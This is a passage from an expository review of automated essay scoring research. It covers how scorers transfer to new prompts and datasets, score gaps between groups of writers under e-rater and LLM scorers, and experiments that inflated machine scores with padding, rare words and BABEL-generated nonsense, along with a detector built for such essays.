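Li and Ng's program first measures about 1,500 features of each essay. Earlier systems had already used many of these, including readability formulas, the number of clauses per sentence, the number of different words and the percentage of positive sentences. Li and Ng added counts of pronouns, of the 100 most frequent words in the training essays, and of pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. They also measured how close each essay is in meaning to its prompt, using a language model that turns both into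 vectors.

The program then rescales the features. It rescales most of the older ones separately for each prompt, so that the shortest essay on a prompt gets a length of 0 and the longest gets a length of 1. An answer of 180 words would be long for ASAP's fourth prompt and very short for its eighth, so raw word counts would be a poor guide for a scorer used on both. The rescaled value indicates whether an essay is long for its own prompt. Rescaling requires a batch of essays on the new prompt, though nobody has to score them, so a teacher with a single essay couldn't use the program in this form.

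The program then discards every feature whose correlation with the human scores in the training set falls below a threshold. A small neural network uses the remaining features to predict a score between 0 and 1, which the program converts to the new prompt's scale.

With only the older features and no filtering, the average QWK on held-out prompts was .65. Adding the new features lowered it to .62 because many of them were noise. Filtering the full set raised it to .70, slightly above the .69 for PMAES, the best neural system in the comparison. An older neural network, designed for prompts it had trained on, scored .47.

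Li and Ng's result is a useful corrective in a field that tends to build more complex scorers. Suleiman and Goweder, in *Factors Influence Cross-Prompt Scoring of Arabic Essays*, similarly complain that researchers seldom compare increasingly complex networks with more basic choices, such as how to split up the text. Newer methods use other kinds of information that might hold across prompts. Do, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Prompt Generalization*, give the scorer a grammatically corrected copy of each essay along with the original. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Improving Prompt Generalization for Cross-prompt Essay Trait Scoring from the Scoring-invariance Perspective*, train a network to focus on information in an essay that reflects its quality. Both papers report gains, but Li and Ng (2026) observe in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* that there is still little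 analysis of why the best systems work.

Essay length is one likely reason. The best predictors of ASAP scores in Li and Ng's list are the numbers of different words, syllables, difficult words and sentences, which all increase with length. Much of what carries over from one ASAP prompt to another could be that longer answers get higher marks. That pattern is real in timed school writing but needn't hold in other genres.

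### Scoring by comparison with other essays

A different approach is to estimate how much better or worse a new essay is than essays with known scores. *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training* (Bexte, Ding and Horbach, 2025) adapted such a method, which had done well on familiar prompts, to new ones.

During training, the program converts two human-scored essays into vectors with Longformer, a pretrained language model made for long texts. It subtracts the second vector from the first and learns to predict the difference between the essays' scores. If the first essay got 0 and the second got 2, the right answer is −2. To score a new essay, the program compares it with 25 reference essays from the training set. It adds each predicted difference to that reference essay's known score and averages the 25 results.

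When prompts have different scales, the program treats each score as a position between the bottom and top of its scale. If a reference essay got 2 on a scale of 0 to 3 and the new essay is scored from 0 to 30, the reference score becomes 20. If the model then predicts that the new essay is worse by a fifth of the scale, it gets 14. This assumes that two thirds of the way up one scale means the same as two thirds of the way up another, which nobody has shown for ASAP.

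Bexte and colleagues first trained their comparison-based scorer on one prompt at a time. On PERSUADE, its average QWK was .75 on new essays about the training prompt and .60 on other prompts. On ASAP, the drop was much larger, from .77 to .44. An ordinary scorer built on the same language model also averaged .60 on PERSUADE's other prompts, so comparison doesn't seem to improve transfer in itself. The comparison-based scorer did transfer better on ASAP, where the ordinary scorer averaged .33. However, the researchers had reduced every ASAP scale to four levels for the ordinary scorer, which could explain part of the difference.

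They then trained on several prompts at once, pairing essays either within a prompt or across prompts. A model that only compares essays on the "Face on Mars" prompt can do fairly well by noticing words like "aliens". Such words are less useful when one essay is about Mars and the other is about distance learning, so training pushes the model more towards qualities that good essays on both subjects share, such as clear transitions.

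The number of training pairs stayed the same (1,495 for PERSUADE and 920 for ASAP), so mixing prompts added variety without adding data. As the researchers mixed in more prompts, performance tended to fall when both essays in a pair came from the same prompt, but held steady or rose when they came from different prompts. In the most extreme case, switching from same-prompt to different-prompt pairs raised QWK on unseen prompts from .26 to .55.

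Pairing essays from different prompts also improved scores on the training prompts, which Bexte and colleagues hadn't expected. On ASAP, once the mixture included at least five prompts, models trained this way did better on unseen prompts than models trained on same-prompt pairs did on their own training prompts. Still, .55 is far below the roughly .75 that a model can reach on the one prompt it trained on. The absolute figures are probably somewhat low because the researchers cut training short to save computing time.

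The result is relevant to reward models because the two answers in each of their training pairs also respond to the same request. Reward models train on far more than 15 different requests, which may well prevent the problem. But comparing two answers to one request does not train the model to ignore whatever is peculiar to that request.

### Other students and more open tasks

Essays on a held-out prompt from the same dataset still come from much the same population of pupils. In *Is One Dataset Enough for Evaluation?*, Eltanbouly, Sayed and Elsayed (2026) tested eight cross-prompt models on three datasets, both within each dataset and by training on one and testing on another. The models performed so inconsistently that the researchers do not consider one dataset enough to develop a scorer that generalises. This is a serious criticism because nearly all the methods in this field have been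 tuned on ASAP.

Li and Ng's *ICLE++* illustrates how much another dataset can differ from ASAP. It consists of 1,008 persuasive essays by university students from 16 countries who were learning English. Most are 500 to 600 words long, so length is little help in telling good essays from bad ones. On ASAP, the best of 86 standard cross-prompt features, the number of different words, correlates .69 with the human score, but none of the 86 correlates more than about .31 on *ICLE++*.

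Li and Ng trained PMAES on each dataset separately and tested it on held-out prompts. It reached a QWK of .60 on ASAP and .25 on *ICLE++*. Two human raters of the *ICLE++* essays reached .81 with each other, so noisy human scores don't explain the gap. But about nine in ten of those essays got between 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, which makes a high QWK harder to reach, and the dataset is less than a tenth the size of ASAP. Two other scorers reached only .40 and .31 even on familiar *ICLE++* prompts, so the new prompts account for only a small part of PMAES's low QWK. With length controlled and little training data, the scorers had learned little that could fail to carry over to a new prompt.

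PMAES's score of .60 on ASAP is well below the .69 it got in the comparison with Li and Ng's own features. When one system's scores on one dataset differ by .09, there is good reason not to give much weight to differences of a few hundredths between systems.

Scorers can also have trouble when a task gives writers more freedom. *Can machine scoring deal with broad and open writing tests* (McCurry, 2010) argues that the usual claims of human-level agreement rest on specific, constrained tasks. On a broad and open writing test, it found two scoring programs less reliable than human markers. A very open prompt could create a problem similar to that of an unfamiliar prompt, though McCurry didn't test held-out prompts. If one pupil argues and another tells a story, a scorer has to handle two genres within a single task, with fewer examples of each. The programs are more than fifteen years old,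 so the result is better evidence that the type of task matters than that machines can't score open writing today.

Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz's later study, *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, had better results with stories. It tested a commercial scorer on two narrative and two persuasive prompts from Australia's national school tests, with a separate model trained for each prompt. Markers scored each text on ten criteria, such as ideas, vocabulary and spelling, and the total was the pupil's mark. The machine's totals typically correlated .85 with a human marker's, compared with .86 between two human markers. The worst result was for paragraphing on one narrative prompt, where the machine reached a QWK of .58 and the humans .72. The scorer's maker worked on the study and ran most of the statistics, but the researchers kept the test essays out of training. It seems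 a program can imitate markers of school stories quite well if it trains on stories written for the same prompt.

### Which change does the most damage?

*Task-Independent Features for Automated Essay Grading* (Zesch, Wojatzki and Scholten-Akoun, 2015) provides the best evidence for separating the effects. The researchers trained a separate scorer on each of the eight ASAP prompts and tested it on each of the other seven, which gives 56 transfers. The loss for each transfer is how far the QWK falls below that of a scorer trained on the target prompt. The researchers divided the prompts into source-based (prompts 3 to 6) and opinion (the persuasive and narrative prompts).

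They also ran each experiment twice, once with all the features and once without those that seemed most tied to a task, such as particular words and phrases and the length of the essay. The second version kept features such as connectives, sentence variety and grammatical errors. Simple averages of the published losses are below.

| Change | Average loss, all features | Average loss, task-bound features removed |
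|---|---|---|
| New prompt of the same type | .37 | .22 |
| New prompt of the other type | .45 | .46 |

Removing the task-bound features cut the loss considerably when the type of task stayed the same, but made no difference when it changed. A scorer that avoids topic words therefore handles new topics better, but it can still score badly on a new type of task, where sentence variety or use of connectives may no longer correlate with a good mark.

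The losses varied a lot from pair to pair. With all the features, the scorer trained on the computers prompt did as well on the libraries prompt as that prompt's own scorer, but the loss in the opposite direction was .40. Both prompts ask for persuasive essays, so testing only one direction could have led to the wrong conclusion about how well scorers transfer within that genre.

Within the opinion group, changing genre did not consistently hurt performance more than changing topic, which is surprising if genre is the main problem. With the task-bound features removed, performance fell by an average of .22 when the scorer moved between a persuasive and a narrative prompt, and by .26 when it moved to the other prompt in the same genre. With all the features, it fell by .30 across genres and .23 within them. But there were only four prompts, and the scorer trained on the laughter prompt was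 poor even on that prompt because it had few essays to learn from. The genres also overlapped, since the libraries prompt told pupils to include their own experiences and the patience prompt let them write more or less what they liked.

No genre was clearly the hardest for Li and Ng's feature-based scorer either. On held-out prompts, its average QWK was .71 for persuasive essays, .70 for source-based answers and .67 for narratives. PMAES instead did best on narratives (.73) and worst on source-based answers (.65). The feature-based scorer's QWK differed far more between the two persuasive prompts (.82 on computers and .60 on libraries) than between genres.

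PERSUADE can be used to compare prompts with and without source texts on the same score scale. Bexte and colleagues report single-prompt training results separately for these two types, which they call integrated and independent.

| Training prompt | Same prompt | Other prompts with a source | Other prompts without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE, with a source | .74 | .58 | .56 |
| PERSUADE, without a source | .77 | .53 | .69 |
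| ASAP, with a source | .78 | .51 | .42 |
| ASAP, without a source | .76 | .40 | .44 |

A PERSUADE scorer trained on essays without a source lost .08 on a new topic and .24 when the new topic also came with a source. Scorers trained on source-based essays lost about the same whether or not the new topic came with a source. This suggests that source-based essays are hard for any scorer that hasn't trained on that particular prompt. If the two types were simply far apart, one would expect both groups of scorers to do better on their own type. The quality of a source-based essay depends partly on how well the pupil used one particular text, and a scorer can't learn to judge that from essays about another text. E-rater's prompt-specific content features helped most on the GRE argument task, where test takers also respond to a given text.

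Of the changes measured separately, moving to source-based writing hurts a scorer most, and a new topic in the same kind of task hurts it least. Changing the dataset may hurt as much as adding a source, but so many things change at once that the cause is hard to find. The effect of adding a source is also mixed with other differences. In PERSUADE, the pupils who wrote from sources were in grades 6 to 10, while the others were in grades 8 to 12. In ASAP, the source-based answers are also much shorter and are scored on narrower scales.

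In another experiment, Li and Ng trained a model to predict an essay's overall score from human scores for qualities such as content and organisation, without the essay itself. On ASAP, it reached a QWK of .88 on familiar prompts and .83 on held-out ones. The way these qualities combine into an overall score therefore seems to change fairly little from prompt to prompt, even in a dataset with three genres. Measuring the qualities is the hard part. When a program had to estimate them and use only those estimates, the QWK on held-out prompts was only about .55.

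None of these studies isolates genre. A study that did would have the same pupils write in two genres for markers who apply similar criteria. It would then train a scorer on one genre and test it on the other, with a new topic in the original genre as a comparison. A change of rubric is a separate problem, which *When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests by giving a scorer rubrics it did not train on. The Australian study by Lazendic and colleagues had data very close to what the genre test needs. Every pupil wrote one narrative and one persuasive text, and nine of the ten marking criteria rest on the same ideas in both genres. But the researchers built a separate scorer for each prompt, so they never tried a persuasive scorer on the stories.

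## Do automated scores mean the same for different groups of writers?

E-rater scored essays on new opinion topics almost as well as essays on familiar ones, but that result was an average over all test takers. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared e-rater's GRE scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The average e-rater and human scores nearly matched for most groups. On the issue task, however, test takers in mainland China averaged 3.74 out of 6 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters.

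Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, found the same problem in more than 750,000 essays. They used the standardised mean difference, which is a group's average machine score minus its average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For all test takers together, the difference was .01 on the issue task and .02 on the argument task. But e-rater scored test takers from mainland China up to .60 above the human raters on the issue task, and African American test takers up to .18 below them on the argument task. ETS's guidelines flag any group whose difference exceeds .10.

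The gap for China persisted in later essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes these figures for the issue task in 2009 and 2010.

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | .68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | .09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −.02 |
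| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | .02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −.09 |

The standardised difference depends on how much a group's scores vary as well as on the gap itself. The gap for test takers from China is .45 points, and the standard deviation of their scores is about .67 (.58 for the human scores and .76 for e-rater's). White test takers' scores varied more, so the same gap would give them a standardised difference of about .59.

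### Why did e-rater overrate some essays?

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that memorised text explained the gap. Coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to learn long, grammatical, all-purpose passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage hardly fits the question, but e-rater will score it as well-organised prose. This explanation fits the smaller gap on the argument task, where generic text is harder to work in. It also fits the fact that e-rater didn't overrate essays from Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. But the evidence is circumstantial, because it doesn't include a count of memorised passages. The contrast with Taiwan also seems to depend on the exam. On TOEFL essays, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, e-rater tended to inflate scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China.

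Perelman suggests that undetected errors also contributed. The classroom version of e-rater correctly identifies only about 40% of errors with articles ("a" and "the"), which Mandarin speakers often find difficult. It is much better at detecting non-standard verb forms, and Perelman thinks this may lower the scores of African Americans whose English uses them. Japanese and Korean also lack articles, yet the table shows that e-rater scored GRE essays from Japan and Korea almost exactly as human raters did, which suggests that missed article errors were not a main cause. The explanation about verb forms is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it directly.

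ETS researchers also compared the groups feature by feature. Issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, but scored higher for organisation and used more sophisticated words. Expert raters then rescored 403 of the essays on which e-rater and the original raters disagreed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content.

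The way e-rater combines features into a score makes this worse. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might decide that an essay full of errors can't get more than a 3, however long it is. E-rater has no such limit, and organisation and development account for more than half of the weight on the issue task, so a long essay can make up for a lot of bad grammar.

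This hardly matters for most test takers, since people who write long, orderly essays in English usually make fewer mistakes too. But the weights produce misleading scores for a group in which longer essays don't tend to have fewer mistakes. This failure is much like applying an essay's length bonus to a poem, except that the task hasn't changed.

### One scorer, eight new prompts, eleven first languages

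A fine-tuned LLM might avoid e-rater's mistakes because it doesn't depend on ten hand-made features. John Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* tested one on new prompts and new groups of writers. The scorer was Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays written for two prompts to output a score from the rubric, the question and the essay.

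Gayed ran the model on TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The essays answer eight prompts that the model had not trained on. ETS publishes only a band for each essay: low (1 to 2 points), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). So Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

The model chose the same band as ETS for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of .702. It was off by two bands on only two essays, both of which it scored high and ETS had rated low. Both texts break off mid-sentence, so the published versions may not be what the human raters read. QWK ranged only from .677 to .730 across the eight prompts. Exact agreement was no higher on the two prompts closest in theme to the training prompts than on the others.

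This is good evidence that the scorer's performance doesn't depend much on which new topic it gets. New topics may still lower performance, because Gayed had no version of the scorer trained on those eight prompts for comparison. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025) did train on them in *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation*, and two of their models reached a QWK of .81 on the same three bands. They used different models and over six times as many training essays, so the new prompts may not explain all of the .11 difference. But they also found that dataset shift and an uneven supply of essays across score levels made scoring less accurate and less reliable.

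All eight prompts also ask for the same kind of agree-or-disagree essay. A scorer that passes this test could still fail on a story or a summary.

### Why compare writers within a band?

The writers' first languages made much more difference than the topics did. Overall agreement with ETS's bands hardly shows this, since it was between 75.6% and 79.8% for every language group. Comparing German and Japanese speakers shows the difference more clearly.

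| | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that ETS rated high | 61.2% | 17.1% |
| Agreement on all essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Agreement on low essays | 20.0% | 63.9% |
| Agreement on medium essays | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Agreement on high essays | 85.6% | 51.6% |

Only 15 German speakers' essays were in the low band, so the 20% is unreliable, but the other two bands contain hundreds of essays from each group. The model tended to score German speakers' essays higher than other essays in the same band, so it correctly identified more of their high essays but also rated many of their medium ones as high. Japanese speakers' essays got lower scores, so the model missed more of their high essays but overrated fewer of their medium ones. These errors largely cancelled out in the overall figure.

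Comparing the model's average score for each group would have been no better. ETS's own raters put far more German than Japanese speakers in the high band, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would also give German speakers higher scores on average. A useful test would compare the model's scores for essays from different groups that human raters judged equally good.

Gayed compared European-language writers (German, French, Italian and Spanish) with East Asian-language writers (Japanese, Korean and Chinese) within each band. The European-language writers scored higher in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium and 0.30 among high. The 11 languages also ranked in nearly the same order in every band, so this was not random noise. The model moved 52% of the European group's low essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

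The regional labels fit these results only roughly, though. On average, Italian speakers' essays scored almost exactly the average for their band. Hindi speakers belong to neither region, but their essays scored nearly as far above the band average as French speakers' did.

### Did the model learn the gap from its training essays?

A shortage of training essays from some groups, which could be fixed by collecting more, doesn't explain the pattern. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the Korean speakers' scores were .34 standard deviations below the average for their bands and the Spanish speakers' were .11 above it. Chinese speakers had written the most training essays, 83, and their scores were .23 below. If a shortage were the cause, languages with more training essays would tend to have higher scores relative to the band average. Across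 the 11 languages the correlation was instead negative, at −.43, though with so few languages it isn't statistically significant.

That rules out a shortage of examples, but training could still matter in other ways. If the Korean speakers' training essays mostly had low scores, the model could have learned to associate their style with low scores, however many essays there were. Gemma had also learned from a huge amount of text before fine-tuning, and Casabianca and colleagues point out that this kind of data typically doesn't represent the cultural diversity of test takers.

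### Could the European-language essays simply be better?

ETS's bands are wide enough that essays in the same band can differ in quality. For example, half of the German speakers' medium essays might deserve a 3.5, 30% a 3 and 20% a 2.5, while 20% of the Japanese speakers' medium essays might deserve a 3.5, 30% a 3 and half a 2.5. The true averages would then be 3.15 and 2.85. Even a perfect scorer would show a gap of 0.30 within the medium band, about as large as the one Gayed found between the two regions.

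Something like this is quite likely. Most German speakers' essays are in the high band and hardly any are in the low one, so their medium essays probably cluster near the top of the medium band. Gayed's tables fit this idea surprisingly well. Across the 11 languages, the share of essays that ETS rated high correlates at about .94 with how far the model's scores lie above or below the average for their bands.

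The same correlation could also come from bias. A model that picks up signs of a writer's first language might pull each essay towards the score that such writers usually get, which would be unfair to a Japanese speaker who writes unusually well. Gayed concludes that the public data can't separate the two explanations. ETS's original half-point scores would probably settle the question, and a second, independent rating of a sample of the essays could too.

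Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose work Gayed summarises, found a similar advantage for German speakers when they used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to score 880 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers (standardised mean difference .29). So the effect probably isn't limited to Gemma. But the researchers didn't separate the essays by band when they compared the groups' agreement with human raters, and they trained the model on essays from the same prompts and language groups.

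The direction of the gap seems to depend on the kind of scorer. An early version of e-rater scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did and Spanish speakers lower. In Gayed's study, the Chinese speakers scored below the average for their bands and the Spanish speakers scored above it.

### LLM scores in American schools

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. The model received the same scoring guide as the human raters but no scored examples. According to The Hechinger Report, its scores averaged 2.8 on a six-point scale, while the human raters' scores averaged 3.7. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than the humans did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower.

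Some or all of the extra loss may occur because GPT-4o rarely gives the top score. It gave three sixes, while human raters gave 732. Asian American pupils had the highest human scores of any group, so this could lower their scores the most. To find out whether GPT-4o treated them differently, one would have to compare pupils with the same human score, as Gayed did with bands.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, did control for the human score. They gave GPT-4o the rubric and three scored examples, then had it score 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics without source texts. One measure, the conditional score difference, estimates how much of the difference between machine and human scores a pupil's group explains after controlling for the human score. Another compares the average size of the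 errors in two groups, whether the machine scores were too high or too low.

In separate sessions, GPT-4o was also asked to guess each writer's gender and whether they were a native speaker of English. It declined to guess the gender of about 92% of writers, and gender had little effect on the scores. It nearly always made a guess about language background. Among writers whose background it guessed correctly, its scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, they were 0.04 points larger for native speakers.

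The study doesn't establish that GPT-4o marks pupils less accurately because it identifies them as non-native speakers. On five of the six topics, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4o's guesses. The non-native speakers it correctly identified presumably made more visible mistakes in their English, and those mistakes alone could have disrupted the scoring. The overall result also depends heavily on one topic, distance learning, which two thirds of the non-native speakers wrote about. On two of the other topics, scoring errors were smaller for the correctly identified non-native speakers than for the native speakers.

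Newer models still show these differences. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and PEG, the descendant of Page's program, on 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders. Both the LLMs and PEG differed from human raters on essays by pupils still learning English. The gaps were larger overall for PEG and subtler for the LLMs. But an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language. Group gaps are common enough to be worth checking for, but their size and even their direction may differ from one model to the next.

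### A gap is not proof of bias

All of these measures treat the human score as correct. Suppose raters take half a point off essays in a certain dialect, although the rubric gives no reason to. An automated scorer that learns this penalty will have a standardised mean difference of zero and pass the fairness check, while one that ignores the dialect will give those writers half a point more than the raters do and be flagged under ETS's guidelines.

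So a gap shows only that the machine and the raters disagree about a group. The mainland China case is unusual because there is a fairly good reason to side with the raters, since a passage that doesn't answer the question shouldn't earn full marks. It is less clear whether the machine's scores or the raters' are more accurate for African American test takers. Ramineni and Williamson left open whether the differences came from faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both. Their review found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the human raters.

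Evidence from outside the scoring session can help show whether the human raters are responsible for the disagreement. Ramineni and colleagues compared both sets of scores with undergraduate grades and with results on other parts of the GRE. Perelman cites research in which e-rater's classroom version predicted course grades accurately for every group except African Americans. The GRE's raters had no part in those grades, so it is harder to blame them for the whole disagreement. But instructors' grades are also human judgements and could have their own biases.

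ETS's solution was to use e-rater only as a check. If its score is within half a point of a human rater's, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the test taker gets the average of the two human scores. With this rule, Ramineni and colleagues found no group differences large enough to flag. They expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader. The rule keeps e-rater's score out of the final score, but it can't correct a prejudice that both human readers share.

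## Can writers raise a machine score with length and rare words?

If memorised passages explain why e-rater overrated essays from mainland China, some students were already gaining marks from the machine by making their essays longer and more polished, and they would have needed to know little about how it works. Human raters also tend to give higher marks to longer essays with less common words, so a scorer trained on their marks will probably reward length and rare words too.

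### Why do longer essays get higher marks?

GRE test takers have half an hour for each essay. Someone who can type, spell and build sentences without much effort has time left to develop the argument, which makes the essay longer and better. Paul Deane of ETS has defended e-rater on roughly these grounds, arguing, in Perelman's summary, that writers who can quickly produce long paragraphs have more attention to spare for reasoning and their audience. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, also describe a "natural link" between length and writing skill in timed tests. Rare words are probably linked to skill too, since people who have read a lot tend to know more of them.

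Perelman doubts that the evidence supports Deane's argument. Much of that evidence comes from studies published between 1994 and 2000, in which primary and middle school children wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and most later work was about the mental effort of spelling and handwriting. GRE test takers, by contrast, are adults who type, so a slow typist with a good argument may score lower than a fast typist with a mediocre one. In Perelman's view, the exam becomes "as much a typing test as it is a writing exercise".

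None of these researchers measured how much of the link between length and marks reflects quality. But the essays in Li and Ng's *ICLE++* are mostly of similar length, and the human raters still agreed well with each other, so they evidently saw differences in quality that had little to do with length.

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, 200 people scored school essays that researchers had altered in various ways, some of which added words but no useful content, such as repeating lines or inserting song lyrics. The altered essays always got lower scores than the originals, but the raters knew each original's score and may have felt they were supposed to go lower. Still, human raters probably reward mostly the content that extra words usually bring.

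That makes length a reasonable sign of quality as long as people write normally. But e-rater can give a longer paragraph much the same credit whether the extra words are an example or filler. On the GRE issue task in 2010, the two features that together track length had over six times as much weight as vocabulary and word length did. Padding should therefore raise a score much more than rare words do, unless the words are extraordinarily rare.

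### Experts try to fool e-rater

Several years before the GRE began using e-rater, ETS researchers recruited 27 writers to try to trick it, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They asked each writer for two essays on every GRE prompt the writer received, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, also scored every essay.

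Wendler and Bridgeman include the results in their collection of GRE research. The writers submitted 63 essays and made predictions for 54 of them. The table compares e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' scores.

| | Writer expected too high a score | Writer expected too low a score |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| Prediction was right | 26 | 10 |
| Right, and off by at least one point | 20 | 6 |
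| Right, and off by at least two points | 8 | 3 |

A gap of half a point doesn't prove much, because the two readers gave different scores to almost half of the essays. But 20 of the 30 attempts to get too high a score succeeded by at least one point on a six-point scale. The two readers' scores correlated .82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated only .42 with one reader's and .37 with the other's.

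Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best, as did repeating them with the first sentence reworded, a few key words changed and the rest reordered. Other writers succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by an American association of English teachers, some essays got a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from humans because they merely agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. The essays that e-rater underrated had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

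These writers had inside information that an ordinary test taker would lack, so the results show how badly e-rater could fail, not how often it did. Powers and colleagues warned that it might not score accurately if used alone in a high-stakes exam. ETS later added checks that detect repeated text and send the essay to human raters. These checks stop the crudest trick but can miss an essay that rambles without repeating itself.

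### Ten rare words in two hundred

Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested an easier strategy for students, which is to memorise impressive words and use them in place of plain ones. A program replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues, between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction scored higher.

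This fits the small weight that e-rater gives to vocabulary. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment shows that a few rare words seldom help, but it didn't test using them in every sentence. It also didn't vary essay length, which should matter more.

### Essays without any meaning

Defenders of machine scoring used to tell critics that expert writers could fool the programs but students couldn't. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman tested this claim using a computer program, which was less intelligent than any student, to write the essays. In 2014, he and three undergraduates took four weeks to write the program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL). A user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL produces well-formed sentences full of long, rare words. An essay about snow and holidays, for example, includes the question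 "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

BABEL's essays got high scores from all four scorers the team could access. The team accessed e-rater by paying to use a GRE practice website, where no human read the essays. BABEL normally produced about 500 words, but e-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman often generated two essays from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs.

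Of the 38 essays that e-rater scored, none got less than a 4 and 16 got a 6, the top mark. The supposed author of one such essay received feedback on the website that it articulated "a clear and insightful position on the issue". Perelman published the length and score of every essay, and sorting them by length shows a pattern in the scores.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average score |
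|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 600 to 949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 950 to 999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

In student essays, length often comes with better thinking, so it is hard to tell which one a scorer rewards. Better thinking can't explain why BABEL's longer essays scored higher, because all its essays are equally meaningless. The sample is small, with only five essays under 600 words, and Perelman did not assign the lengths at random, but this is still the most direct evidence here that e-rater rewarded length itself. Length was not the only factor, since around 500 words of nonsense were enough for a 4.

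Perelman also mentions a short text that scored poorly. Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, reported that several early scorers gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. This example is less convincing because the speech was written to dedicate a cemetery, not to answer an exam question, so it isn't clear what score it should get.

### A detector that recognises BABEL

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar scored the essays somewhat lower on three of the tasks. Scores hardly changed on a test for future teachers, and didn't change at all on a task that involves comparing two sources. The researchers agreed that the scores were still "much higher than deserved".

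They suggest that this happens because e-rater uses the value of each feature without checking whether that value is normal. The words in BABEL's essays were so rare that the essays' values on e-rater's vocabulary feature hardly overlapped with those of the students' essays. A human reader would find such vocabulary suspicious, but a weighted sum counts it as very good. Being five standard deviations above average on a feature with a weight of 4% raises an essay's score as much as being two thirds of a standard deviation above average in organisation.

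The same oddness makes BABEL essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell BABEL essays from students' essays by their e-rater features. After training on 165,070 essays, it correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set, of which 21,851 were from BABEL and 19,409 were by students.

To see how often the detector would wrongly flag real students, the researchers also ran it on 434,656 exam essays. The results listed by task add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the number for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given one of the flagged essays a 2, and had given the rest a 1 or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes exam, a flagged essay would go to another human reader.

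So the detector causes very few false alarms, but its perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the nonsense in the training and test sets came from the same program and the same prompts. The result shows that the detector can recognise BABEL's essays, but not whether it can recognise other nonsense. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that BABEL's essays are in some ways easier to spot than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text.

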